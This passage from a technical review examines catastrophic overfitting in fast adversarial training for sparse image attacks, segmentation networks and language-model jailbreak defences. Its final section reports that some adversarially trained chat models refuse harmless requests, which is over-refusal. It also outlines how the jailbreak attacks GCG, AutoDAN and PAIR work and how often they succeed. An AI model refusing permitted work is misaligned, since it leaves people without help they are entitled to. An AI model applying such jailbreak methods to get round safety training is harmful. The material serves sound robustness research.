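The constant a limits how fast the gradients of the network's outputs change with the weights, b limits how fast those gradients change with the input, and c limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. The first term shrinks to zero as the two weight settings get closer. The second term may not, because a tiny change in the weights can make a different set of pixels the most damaging to perturb. The worst perturbation then jumps to another part of the image, and the training gradient can jump too.

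The possible size of that jump depends on the threat model. Their formulas give these largest Euclidean distances between two allowed changes on CIFAR-10, at the training budgets they treat as standard:

| Threat model | Budget | Largest distance between two changes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 120 pixels | 26.8 |
| L1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

These upper limits allow large jumps under L0 but don't show that they happen. Zhong and colleagues therefore also measured the curvature of the loss in trained networks by estimating the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. When these eigenvalues are large, a small weight update can change the gradient a lot. The L0 eigenvalues were far larger than those for L1, L2 and L∞, even when the L0 attacker could change only one pixel, and they grew with the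 training budget.

The distance between worst changes does not by itself explain the one-pixel result. Two one-pixel changes can be at most √6, or about 2.4, apart, which is less than the limits for L1 and L∞ in the table. If distance were the main source of roughness, the one-pixel loss should be smoother than the L1 and L∞ losses, but it was rougher. The large change that an L0 attacker can make to a single value may also contribute.

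The comparison also mixes the effects of the norm and the collapse, because only the L0 network, which came from plain one-step training, had collapsed. The L1 network was trained with Fast-EG-L1, the L∞ network with GradAlign, and the L2 network with one-step training at a budget where collapse does not occur. A collapsed L∞ network might also have a rough loss landscape.

The same problem affects another of their measurements, the distance between the weight gradients that one-step and multi-step attacks produce. It was 15.8 for the L0 network and less than 0.001 for each of the other three. But the L0 network was also the only one that had collapsed, so the gap may come from the collapse rather than the norm.

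### Collapse with twenty steps

The better evidence for the roughness argument comes from a change to 20-step training. Sparse-PGD normally stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Zhong and colleagues removed this rule, so that the attack always used all 20 steps. They trained with a budget of 40 pixels because training without the rule diverged at 120. Robustness to Sparse-AutoAttack collapsed, and the gradients with respect to the weights became much larger.

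Stopping early weakens the training attack because it leaves images just past the decision boundary. Under L∞, weaker attacks usually make collapse more likely. Here the weaker attack kept training stable, which is hard to explain if the only problem is that the attack is too weak to find good locations. The result fits the idea that very damaging sparse changes produce gradients too large and erratic for training to follow.

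The experiment doesn't show whether this is the same failure as in one-step training. Zhong and colleagues tracked accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack and the size of the gradients, but not accuracy under the 20-step training attack, so the network may have lost robustness to that attack too.

### Why the L∞ remedies fail

Zhong, Huang and Liu, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, the revised version of their paper, tuned several existing remedies for the L0 setting. Together with the results in the first version, these give a fairly broad comparison on CIFAR-10 at ε = 20:

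| Method | What it adds | Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | a penalty for misaligned input gradients | 0.0% |
| ATTA | reuse of earlier adversarial changes | 0.0% |
| Label smoothing | the same softened label for every image of a class | 0.0% |
| Free-AT | one gradient for both the weights and the attack | 8.9% |
| Fast-BAT | a different formulation of the two-level problem | 14.1% |
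| MART | extra weight on misclassified images | 48.0% |
| NuAT | a penalty on output differences | 51.9% |
| AdvLC | a penalty on output differences | 59.6% |

Most of the methods at the top of the table straighten the loss near the image or change the starting point of the attack. GradAlign, for example, compares gradients at points a short distance apart. An L0 attack may change a colour value across its entire range, so the loss can look linear over that short distance and still be highly nonlinear at the attacked image. As under L1, a small change in the gradient can also change which pixels the attack selects. Zhong and colleagues also judge adaptive step sizes inadequate for L0, but their comparison includes no result for that approach.

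The two methods that did best, NuAT and AdvLC, limit how far the network's output on an attacked image can move from its output on the clean one. TRADES does the same, which is probably partly why one-step sTRADES did not collapse. So not every technique developed for L∞ fails under L0.

### Soft labels and Fast-LS-L0

A soft label gives some probability to classes other than the correct one. Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels lower their upper bound on how quickly the adversarial loss can change with the model's weights. They also prove that a trade-off loss, which mixes clean and adversarial loss, reduces the gap term. They give the adversarial loss a weight of 0.75, which shrinks the part of the gap that depends on δ₁ and δ₂ by a quarter.

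They combined these ideas in several ways, always with a one-step attack. The soft labels come from self-adaptive training, which keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image. Each update combines 90% of the old label with 10% of the current prediction. The added noise comes from an L0 version of N-FGSM, which changes random pixels before the attack starts. The last two columns use sTRADES, one with an attack that maximises the classification loss and the other with an attack that maximises the difference between clean and attacked outputs.

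| Addition | Plain loss | Trade-off loss | sTRADES, classification loss | sTRADES, output difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Soft labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Soft labels and noise | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

Training with the trade-off loss alone still collapsed. Soft labels alone raised accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, which was most of the improvement. The first version of the paper attributes the removal of the collapse to soft labels, while the revised version attributes it to soft labels combined with the trade-off loss. These runs used soft labels only in the second half of training, so the network without the trade-off loss had already spent 50 epochs in the setting that leads to 0.0%. If it had collapsed by then, the soft labels restored some of its robustness.

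The theorem about soft labels cannot be the full explanation, though. It covers any label that gives every class some weight, including those from ordinary label smoothing, which left accuracy at 0.0%. The labels that worked come from the network's own predictions, so they differ between images and are softest where the network is unsure. TRADES has a similar effect, because the output on the clean image acts as the label for the attacked one. Zhong and colleagues do not isolate why these labels work when uniformly smoothed ones do not.

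The recommended method, Fast-LS-L0, combines sTRADES, soft labels and noise. On CIFAR-10 it reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, compared with 65.5% after 5 hours and 22 minutes for 20-step training with the same additions. Clean accuracy was about 82% for both. Robust accuracy varied by about 0.7 points over three seeds, so the 2.5-point gap is probably real. Without soft labels and noise, 20-step sTRADES reached 61.7% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was about seven points higher than the one-step method's.

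The gap is larger on other datasets:

| Dataset and test budget | Fast-LS-L0 | 20-step sTRADES with the same additions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 63.0%, 50 minutes | 65.5%, 5 h 22 min |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 52.2%, 1 h 5 min | 55.3%, 5 h 40 min |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 72.4%, 44 hours | 77.8%, 360 hours |
| GTSRB traffic signs, 12 pixels | 63.2%, 7 minutes | 75.2%, 1 h 7 min |

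One-step training therefore offers a good trade-off on CIFAR-10 and a worse one on traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 result also seems free of serious gradient masking, since the network's accuracy was similar under the stronger version of Sparse-PGD (67.2%) and Sparse-RS (65.4%). With plain 20-step training, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 39 points.

In the revised paper, Zhong and colleagues trained Fast-LS-L0 with budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and none of the runs collapsed. Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was 61.4%, 62.1% and 63.0%. If poor locations were enough to cause the collapse, the 20-pixel run should have been at risk, since it lacks the larger budget that is supposed to improve them. The noise may have improved the locations a little, but sTRADES with soft labels and no noise also reached 61.4% at the larger budget. Poor locations therefore seem to make the collapse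 possible, while the loss determines whether it happens.

Smoothing also helps under other norms, but less than under L0. Adding it to Fast-EG-L1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.4% to 49.2%. Adding it to GradAlign raised accuracy by about three points under both L2 and L∞.

### Is this the same collapse?

Zhong and colleagues report that training fails differently under L0, which casts some doubt on calling the failure catastrophic overfitting. Under L∞, L2 and L1, they write, a network becomes almost perfectly robust to the one-step attack and loses all robustness to multi-step attacks within a few batches. They did not see this sudden change under L0, where accuracy on clean images instead fluctuated sharply throughout training, even late on, when the learning rate was low and training normally settles.

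The end state still closely matches catastrophic overfitting. The network trained with a 20-pixel budget correctly classified 90.4% of one-step adversarial images but none from a stronger attack with the same budget, a larger gap than any ordinary weak defence has.

It is less clear whether the network was ever robust, because its robustness never dropped suddenly. It may have learned to recognise the single-step perturbations from the start. A collapse can also be gradual, as in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's DeepFool run, but that network was clearly robust before it declined.

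The fluctuations suggest that optimisation is unstable, in addition to the overfitting. A network that has only learned to recognise a weak attack has an easy training task, so its clean accuracy should stay fairly steady. In Pan's L∞ run, it even rose during the collapse. The L0 network trained with 120 pixels ended at 32.5% clean accuracy, which points to instability, as does the divergence of 20-step training without early stopping.

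On this evidence, the L0 failure has the same outcome as catastrophic overfitting but probably develops differently. Checking accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack every few dozen batches would show whether robustness appears and then vanishes. Switching to 20-step Sparse-PGD for a few batches after a failure would show whether the network recovers as quickly as the FGSM-trained networks that Li, Jana and colleagues repaired. A quick recovery would suggest that the network had kept useful features from an earlier robust phase, while a slow one would suggest that it had never learned them.

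## Does the collapse occur in segmentation and other vision tasks?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Some adversarially trained segmentation networks look robust under short attacks but fail completely under long ones, as networks do after catastrophic overfitting. But the studies that trained these networks did not track robustness to a strong attack during training, so they do not demonstrate a collapse. For most of these networks, a likelier explanation is that short attacks are unusually weak in segmentation, for both training and testing.

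### Why short attacks stall

An attack on a classifier has to change one decision, whereas an attack on a segmentation network has to change as many pixel decisions as possible with a single perturbation of the image. A typical training crop of 473 × 473 pixels involves 223,729 decisions. The usual attack maximises the cross-entropy loss averaged over pixels, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to a pixel's correct class.

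This loss keeps growing after the network has misclassified a pixel. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, bound the length of its gradient with respect to the pixel's K class scores:

√(K/(K−1)) · (1 − p) ≤ gradient length ≤ √((1 − p)² + (1 − p))

With 21 classes, the gradient length is between 0.10 and 0.33 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9, and between 1.01 and 1.40 for a badly misclassified pixel with p = 0.01. The pixel that is already misclassified therefore counts at least three times as much in the attack as the one that is still classified correctly.

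The two pixels' gradients can also have opposite signs. Suppose that, for one input value, the loss gradient is 1.0 for a misclassified pixel A and −0.3 for a correctly classified pixel B. The sum is 0.7, so the attack raises the value. This increases the loss on pixel A, which gains nothing because A is already misclassified, and reduces the loss on pixel B, which makes B harder to misclassify.

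One attack step is often far too few to test a segmentation model's robustness. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked normally trained networks under an L∞ limit of 0.006, or about 1.5/255. On the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC, FGSM left 74.7% of pixels correctly classified and 20-step PGD left 30.5%. On the street scenes of Cityscapes, FGSM left 85.1% and PGD left 26.1%. One step is also weak against ordinary classifiers, but in segmentation even 50 steps can be too few. Croce and colleagues found that their own attack became substantially stronger between 50 and 300 steps.

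### How SegPGD reweights the pixels

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into a part from correctly classified pixels and a part from misclassified ones. At step t of T, their attack maximises

(1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of misclassified pixels), where λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

The first step gives the misclassified pixels no weight, and later steps gradually increase their weight until both groups count almost equally. In a three-step attack, λ is 0, then 1/6, then 1/3. For the input value in the example above, the weighted gradient is −0.30 at the first step, −0.08 at the second and +0.13 at the third, assuming the two gradients do not change. The attack therefore lowers the value twice to push pixel B toward misclassification, then raises it once to keep pixel A misclassified.

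The third step matters because, as Gu and colleagues found, the attack works poorly if λ stays at zero. It then ignores pixels that are already misclassified, and the model classifies some of them correctly again.

With a single step, only the first weighting applies. This version, SegFGSM, lowered the overlap score of an ordinary VOC network from 36.8% to 30.8%, but that of an adversarially trained Cityscapes network only from 57.5% to 56.5%. Better weights therefore do little to strengthen a one-step attack once a network has had some adversarial training. Gu and colleagues write that one-step adversarial training does not work well on segmentation networks because its examples are not effective enough, but they report no one-step training run.

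### Training with three and seven steps

Segmentation studies report two scores, pixel accuracy and mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the network labels correctly. For each class, intersection-over-union is the number of pixels correctly given that class divided by the number given that class by the network, the true labels, or both. mIoU is the average of this score over the classes. If an image has 90 pixels of sky and 10 of bird and the network labels everything as sky, pixel accuracy is 90% but mIoU is 45%, because the score for bird is zero.

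Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet, a common segmentation network, at ε = 8/255 with PGD or SegPGD. They used steps of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and trained on clean images in half of each batch. These are the mIoU scores of the finished networks under PGD at the same ε:

| Training attack | VOC, 10 steps | VOC, 100 steps | Cityscapes, 10 steps | Cityscapes, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.8% | 4.0% |
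| SegPGD, 3 steps | 26.6% | 14.5% | 33.5% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 21.8% | 17.0% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 25.7% | 19.2% | 27.1% | 23.1% |

On Cityscapes, testing with too few attack steps can rank networks in the wrong order. Under a 10-step attack, the network trained with three PGD steps looks slightly better than the one trained with seven. Under a 100-step attack, the three-step network's score falls to almost zero, while the seven-step network loses only about three points.

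The weak test clearly overestimated robustness, but the result doesn't look much like the collapse in classifiers. In Pan's FGSM run, PGD-10 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0.5%. Here mIoU declines steadily as the attack gets longer, from 28.8% at 10 steps to 17.3% at 20, 9.3% at 40 and 4.0% at 100. This suggests that the attack makes slow progress against a weak defence, although it doesn't rule out that the network was more robust earlier in training. Gu and colleagues give no scores for the three-step attack used in training, so it is also unclear how well the network had learned to resist it.

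SegPGD helped three-step training on Cityscapes a good deal, but it added less than a point on VOC under the 100-step test. With seven steps, it added only 0.3 points on Cityscapes. Extra steps therefore mattered more than SegPGD's loss weighting on Cityscapes, though seven-step training needs about twice as many gradient computations as three-step training. Gu and colleagues averaged over only two runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

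Researchers are still studying which attack to use for training. *FSPGD* (2025) introduces an attack that also disrupts a network's internal features, and reports that training on its examples gave competitive or better mIoU under strong attacks on two common architectures. Like the SegPGD results, these compare networks after training.

### A stronger test and the fall of DDC-AT

Croce and colleagues built a stronger test, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), from three losses that each limit the influence of misclassified pixels. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's probabilities and the true label, whose gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the true class approaches zero. The second applies cross-entropy only to pixels that are still correct. The third does the same but gives rare classes more weight to reduce mIoU.

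For each loss, SEA runs 300 steps of an attack with an adaptive step size. It uses a budget of 2ε for the first 90 steps and 1.5ε for the next 90, then shrinks the perturbation to fit a budget of ε for the last 120. Starting with a larger budget helps because the search at ε sometimes gets stuck. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image.

SEA exposed the weakness of DDC-AT, an earlier defence that trains with three attack steps and adds branches to the network. On VOC at ε = 8/255, Gu and colleagues measured an mIoU of 28.5% for DDC-AT's released PSPNet under 10-step PGD and 10.5% under 100 steps. Croce and colleagues tested a DDC-AT PSPNet with almost the same clean mIoU and found 1.3% under 300 steps of SegPGD and 0.0% under SEA. Even at 2/255, SEA left only 0.2% of pixels correct. Weak tests therefore overestimated DDC-AT's robustness too, and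 there is no record of whether it was ever robust.

The same may happen to the three-step networks that Gu and colleagues trained with SegPGD. On VOC, their mIoU under 100-step PGD was only three to four points above that of DDC-AT. Croce and colleagues could not test these networks because they are not public.

SEA may not be the strongest segmentation attack either, so a robust score under any single attack is provisional. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), where the attacker chooses q. With q = −1, a pixel with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with p = 0.01 gets 0.0001. With q = 1, every pixel gets a weight of 1, as in ordinary cross-entropy. They found that the best fixed q depends on the dataset, the architecture and ε, so their attack starts with a negative q and raises it towards 1. Across their experiments,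 it had a better average rank than SegPGD and two of SEA's three losses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the masked cross-entropy without class weights.

### Two-step training that leaves no robustness

Croce and colleagues also trained their own networks, and one of these results comes closest to catastrophic overfitting. They trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone at ε = 4/255, using two or five PGD steps of size 0.01. The backbone extracts features from the image and usually comes from a classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared an ordinary backbone with one that adversarial training had already made robust. Each cell below gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU. ADE20K is a harder dataset with 150 classes.

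| Data, steps and epochs | Backbone | Clean images | SEA at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 2 steps, 50 epochs | ordinary | 93.4% / 77.4% | 2.6% / 0.1% |
| VOC, 2 steps, 300 epochs | ordinary | 93.1% / 76.3% | 86.5% / 59.6% |
| VOC, 2 steps, 50 epochs | robust | 92.9% / 75.9% | 86.7% / 60.8% |
| VOC, 5 steps, 50 epochs | ordinary | 91.9% / 73.1% | 86.7% / 59.0% |
| VOC, 5 steps, 50 epochs | robust | 92.7% / 75.2% | 88.6% / 64.9% |
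| ADE20K, 2 steps, 128 epochs | ordinary | 73.4% / 36.4% | 0.4% / 0.0% |
| ADE20K, 2 steps, 128 epochs | robust | 72.0% / 34.7% | 45.9% / 15.1% |
| ADE20K, 5 steps, 128 epochs | ordinary | 68.0% / 26.1% | 52.2% / 12.8% |
| ADE20K, 5 steps, 128 epochs | robust | 70.5% / 31.7% | 55.5% / 17.2% |

Two-step training with an ordinary backbone failed on VOC after 50 epochs and on ADE20K after 128. The ADE20K network was barely robust at any perturbation size. SEA reduced its pixel accuracy to 27.5% at 0.5/255 and to 0.8% at 1/255, a quarter of the training budget. Croce and colleagues note that 50 epochs of two-step training are enough to make ImageNet classifiers robust, so the failure is specific to this setting.

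These scores fit two explanations. The network may have learned to resist the two-step attack but lost, or never gained, resistance to stronger ones. Alternatively, training may have been too weak or too short to make a fragile backbone robust. Croce and colleagues publish neither scores under the two-step attack nor a training curve, either of which would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect of longer training favours the second explanation. With the same two-step attack and ordinary backbone, training for 300 epochs on VOC gave 86.5% pixel accuracy under SEA, compared with 2.6% for the shorter run. In classifiers, longer training usually makes catastrophic overfitting more likely because the network has more time to collapse. However, the longer run also raised the learning rate over 30 epochs instead of 5, and the faster rise in the shorter run could have triggered a collapse.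 The longer run may also have collapsed and then recovered.

High clean accuracy does not show whether a run has failed. Pan saw clean accuracy rise while a classifier collapsed, and the failed VOC network had the highest clean scores in the table, but the successful 300-epoch network was only 0.3 points behind in pixel accuracy.

The backbone made the biggest difference. With a robust one, two attack steps and 50 epochs were enough on VOC, and took about a sixth of the computation of the 300-epoch run. Adversarially trained networks tend to have a smoother loss, so a two-step attack probably gets closer to the worst-case perturbation from the first batch onwards. Five steps still worked better than two at 8/255, twice the training budget, where the five-step VOC network kept 71.7% of pixels correct and the two-step one 50.2%.

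SEA relies on gradients, so it could overestimate the robustness of the networks that scored well. Croce and colleagues found that accuracy eventually fell to zero as ε grew, which is some evidence against gradient masking. They also attacked a robust ADE20K network with perturbations made on other networks. Its pixel accuracy stayed at or above 66.3% at 4/255, compared with 55.3% under SEA, so the transferred attacks revealed no weakness that SEA had missed. Overestimation is not a concern for the networks that failed, because SEA found adversarial inputs for them.

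### FGSM training on segmentation networks

Qu and colleagues tested FastADT, their name for Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training, with a 50-step attack that gives more weight to pixels whose predictions are easiest to change. They estimate how easy a pixel's prediction is to change using its certified radius, a distance within which no L2 change can alter the prediction of a noise-averaged version of the network.

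Under an L2 limit of 10, the FastADT networks kept 41.4% pixel accuracy on VOC, 45.6% on Cityscapes and 29.2% on ADE20K. This limit is 20 times the 0.5 common on CIFAR-10, but segmentation images are much larger. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 1,024 × 512 Cityscapes image with values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 2/255.

The VOC result looks like a weak defence rather than a collapse. An undefended network had 95% clean pixel accuracy and 13.7% under the same attack, so the training gave the finished network some robustness. Qu and colleagues report results for several test budgets but not robust accuracy during training, so they could have missed a temporary collapse. The 50-step test may also be too short, given how far DDC-AT's scores fell under longer attacks.

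Two inconsistencies weaken the result further. The appendix describes FGSM with a random start, but the main text says FastADT trains on PGD perturbations. If the networks did train on PGD examples, the experiment provides no evidence about one-step training. The main text also gives a different VOC figure, 45.6%, at the same L2 limit in a later comparison.

### Detection, depth and image encoders

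Croce and colleagues group object detection with segmentation as tasks where attacks are much harder to optimise than in classification. A detector adds up losses over many candidate boxes, so an attack could keep targeting an object that the detector already misses. That would make a short training attack weak for the same reason as in segmentation, but whether training then collapses depends on how the network adapts.

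In depth estimation, which predicts a distance for every pixel, whether the attack has the same problem as in segmentation depends on how the test measures error. Under a squared-error loss, a pixel that is off by 5 metres has ten times the gradient of one that is off by 0.5 metres. If the test measures average error, making the first pixel worse still counts as damage. If the test counts the pixels within a fixed tolerance, making a pixel worse when it is already outside the tolerance does not change the score.

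An image encoder that produces one vector per image has no such competition between outputs. A low-compute attack on it could still fail because the loss curves sharply or because the network learns to recognise the perturbations, as He and colleagues argue for classifiers. Segmentation results are therefore a poor guide to how encoders will behave, and a claim of collapse in any of these tasks should be tested with a strong attack on that task, run repeatedly during training.

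## Does cheap embedding-space adversarial training make language models overfit to weak attacks?

Published results neither show nor rule out a collapse in embedding-space adversarial training of language models. Researchers have mostly tested finished models with text attacks, which matter most in practice but can't show whether a model lost its resistance to strong embedding attacks during training. The results do show two other failures. Some models resist embedding changes but still answer harmful requests that an attacker has rewritten, and some refuse harmless requests.

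### The cost of attacking text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training against jailbreaks needs an inner maximisation, as it does for images, but the search is much harder because the attacker has to choose tokens. A gradient step can't move one token slightly towards a more damaging one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker could add about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes to a prompt.

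Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used suffix attack, uses gradients to narrow down the replacement tokens and then runs the model on hundreds of candidates at each step. Mazeika and colleagues built an adversarial training method, R2D2, on a shortened version of it. In 2024, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, compared its cost with that of their own methods, CAT and CAPO, which alter the vectors that represent the tokens. In this comparison, a pass is one forward or backward run of the model:

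| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates in training | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes in training | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

CAPO needed about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer. Part of the reduction comes from shorter training, but most comes from using an attack that takes fewer passes.

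### Embedding changes before chat models

The first layer of a language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Embeddings can change gradually, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Researchers first used this on text classifiers, mainly to make them more accurate. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of training on sentiment analysis. Training with perturbed embeddings gave the best accuracy on ordinary new text, but adding altered sentences to the data, or attacking the text itself during training, made the classifiers more robust.

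They also describe earlier work in which embedding training performed better without any limit on the size of the change. Removing the limit makes sense when the goal is accuracy, but it leaves no fixed threat model for testing whether a collapse occurs. These results also gave little reason to expect that embedding training would protect a chat model from jailbreaks written in tokens.

### How CAT works

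CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, fine-tunes a chat model on harmful prompts and ordinary conversations. Each harmful prompt x comes with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always the same one-sentence refusal. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Add a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the prompt, with a Euclidean length of at most ε.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ)), keeping each δᵢ within its limit.
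3. Update the model so that, on the changed prompt, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. In the same update, train on unaltered ordinary conversations, which make up seven eighths of the data.

The update minimises

−0.5 · log f(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(yᵤ | xᵤ)

where f gives the probability of an answer and (xᵤ, yᵤ) is an ordinary question with its answer. The attack is targeted, which means that it pushes towards one particular harmful answer. In image training, the attack usually just raises the loss on the correct label. The second term has no lower limit, since a model can always make the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training and led models to refuse harmless requests, so they largely switch the term off once it falls below a threshold.

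They set ε to a fraction of the average length of a model's embeddings, 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For the smaller Gemma and Phi-3-mini, the main text gives 0.1, but the table of CAT settings lists 0.3. The step size α was 0.001 for the two small models and 0.0001 for the others. The limit ε applies to each token separately, so the total change to a 20-token prompt can have a length of up to √20 · ε, about 4.5ε.

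The set of perturbations allowed in training probably contains few real prompts apart from the original. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 14 times the distance that ε = 0.1 permits. Jailbreaks also add tokens or rewrite the whole request, which the training threat model doesn't cover, so whether the training helps against them is an empirical question.

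### How CAPO avoids the ordinary conversations

CAPO, continuous adversarial preference optimisation, uses the same attack but drops the ordinary data. It compares the model under training with the original model f₀, through the quantity

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

and penalises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. Suppose that the original model gives the refusal a log-probability of −5 and the harmful answer −8, a gap of 3 in favour of refusing. CAPO then aims for a gap of 5 under attack. If the attack reverses the preference, so that the harmful answer leads by 1, h is −4 and the penalty is 36. A gap larger than 5 also incurs a penalty, so training does not push the model towards ever stronger refusals.

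The original model receives the prompt without the embedding change. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when they also attacked the original model's input. They tested this in a version based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model to prefer one answer over another.

### Three failures that look alike

A model trained this way can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test:

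| Failure | Behaviour of the model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low resistance to stronger embedding attacks | It withstands the training attack but gives harmful answers under a longer attack within the same ε | An embedding attack with many steps and restarts at the training ε |
| Poor transfer to real prompts | It withstands embedding changes but not jailbreaks made of tokens | Several kinds of text attack |
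| Excess refusals | It declines harmless requests | Harmless requests worded like the harmful ones |

A language model shows the counterpart of catastrophic overfitting if it resists stronger embedding attacks at one point in training and loses that resistance later in the same run. Poor transfer to other types of attack can occur without this collapse, much as an image classifier trained under an L∞ limit can fail under an L1 attack. Excess refusals can hide both failures, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

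### Transfer and refusals in the results

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite the request. They used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

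| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
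| Mistral-7B | original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Training on embedding changes clearly helped against GCG. The embedding attack was necessary, because the same preference training without any attack left GCG's success rate within 2.5 points of the original on Gemma and Phi-3-mini.

The robustness from CAT transferred poorly to PAIR, whose success was unchanged against Phi-3-mini and only slightly lower against Mistral-7B. PAIR may be harder to stop than GCG because it can reword the whole harmful request, whereas GCG leaves the request in place and adds a suffix. CAPO, which trains with the same kind of embedding attack, stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3-mini, so transfer also depends on the loss and the data.

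R2D2 had the worst refusal problem, although it trains on real tokens. The R2D2-trained model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. It also refused 308 of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when Xhonneux and colleagues asked them in the model's usual chat format. A CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, and a CAPO-trained Phi-3-mini refused 2. These refusals don't show up in standard knowledge tests because those tests usually leave out the chat format.

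R2D2's refusals partly depended on grammar. The model refused commands that began "Tell me", whether harmful or not, but answered the same requests when they were polite questions. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded the HarmBench requests politely, 12.5% succeeded against it, although GCG and AutoDAN had never succeeded. The real figure may be higher, because the automatic judge marked some unsafe answers as safe. R2D2 had overfit to the wording of its training requests, which can happen even when the training attack is strong.

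### Checks with stronger embedding attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked Gemma and Phi-3-mini models with embedding changes for 100 steps, ten times as many as in training, while keeping the changes within the training limit. The CAT and CAPO models resisted this attack better than the original models did. This is evidence against a complete collapse of robustness in ten-step training, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge because they report the loss under attack instead of the share of harmful answers.

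They also removed the limit on the embedding change, and the attack then broke every model. Unlimited attacks should always succeed, so a failure would have suggested gradient masking. The success is weaker evidence against masking, because gradients can be misleading close to the original prompt but useful further away.

In a third result, the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) across several CAPO-trained Gemma models. Together, these figures imply that only four models were compared. Xhonneux and colleagues also list four values of ε for which the GCG loss ranged from near 0 to 14.9 and the MMLU score from about 0.39 to 0. If these are the same four models, one of the points behind the correlation is a model that scored 0 on MMLU.

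### One attack step in place of ten

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step as large as ε, the setting most similar to FGSM training. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for the ten-step version. That gap is only four requests out of 40, so it could easily be chance. The one-step model lost slightly more knowledge, with its MMLU score falling 2.5 points below the original, compared with 1.4 for ten steps. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the two versions as comparably robust and the experiment as preliminary.

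The result is promising for low-compute training, but GCG can't reveal a collapse. A model that had learned to resist only the one-step embedding change would fail against a multi-step embedding attack at the same ε, and Xhonneux and colleagues did not report such an attack on the one-step model. GCG also uses gradients to choose its candidates, so masked gradients could weaken it, though it reduces this problem by running the model on every candidate. PAIR and AutoDAN don't need the model's gradients, but the one-step experiment did not include them.

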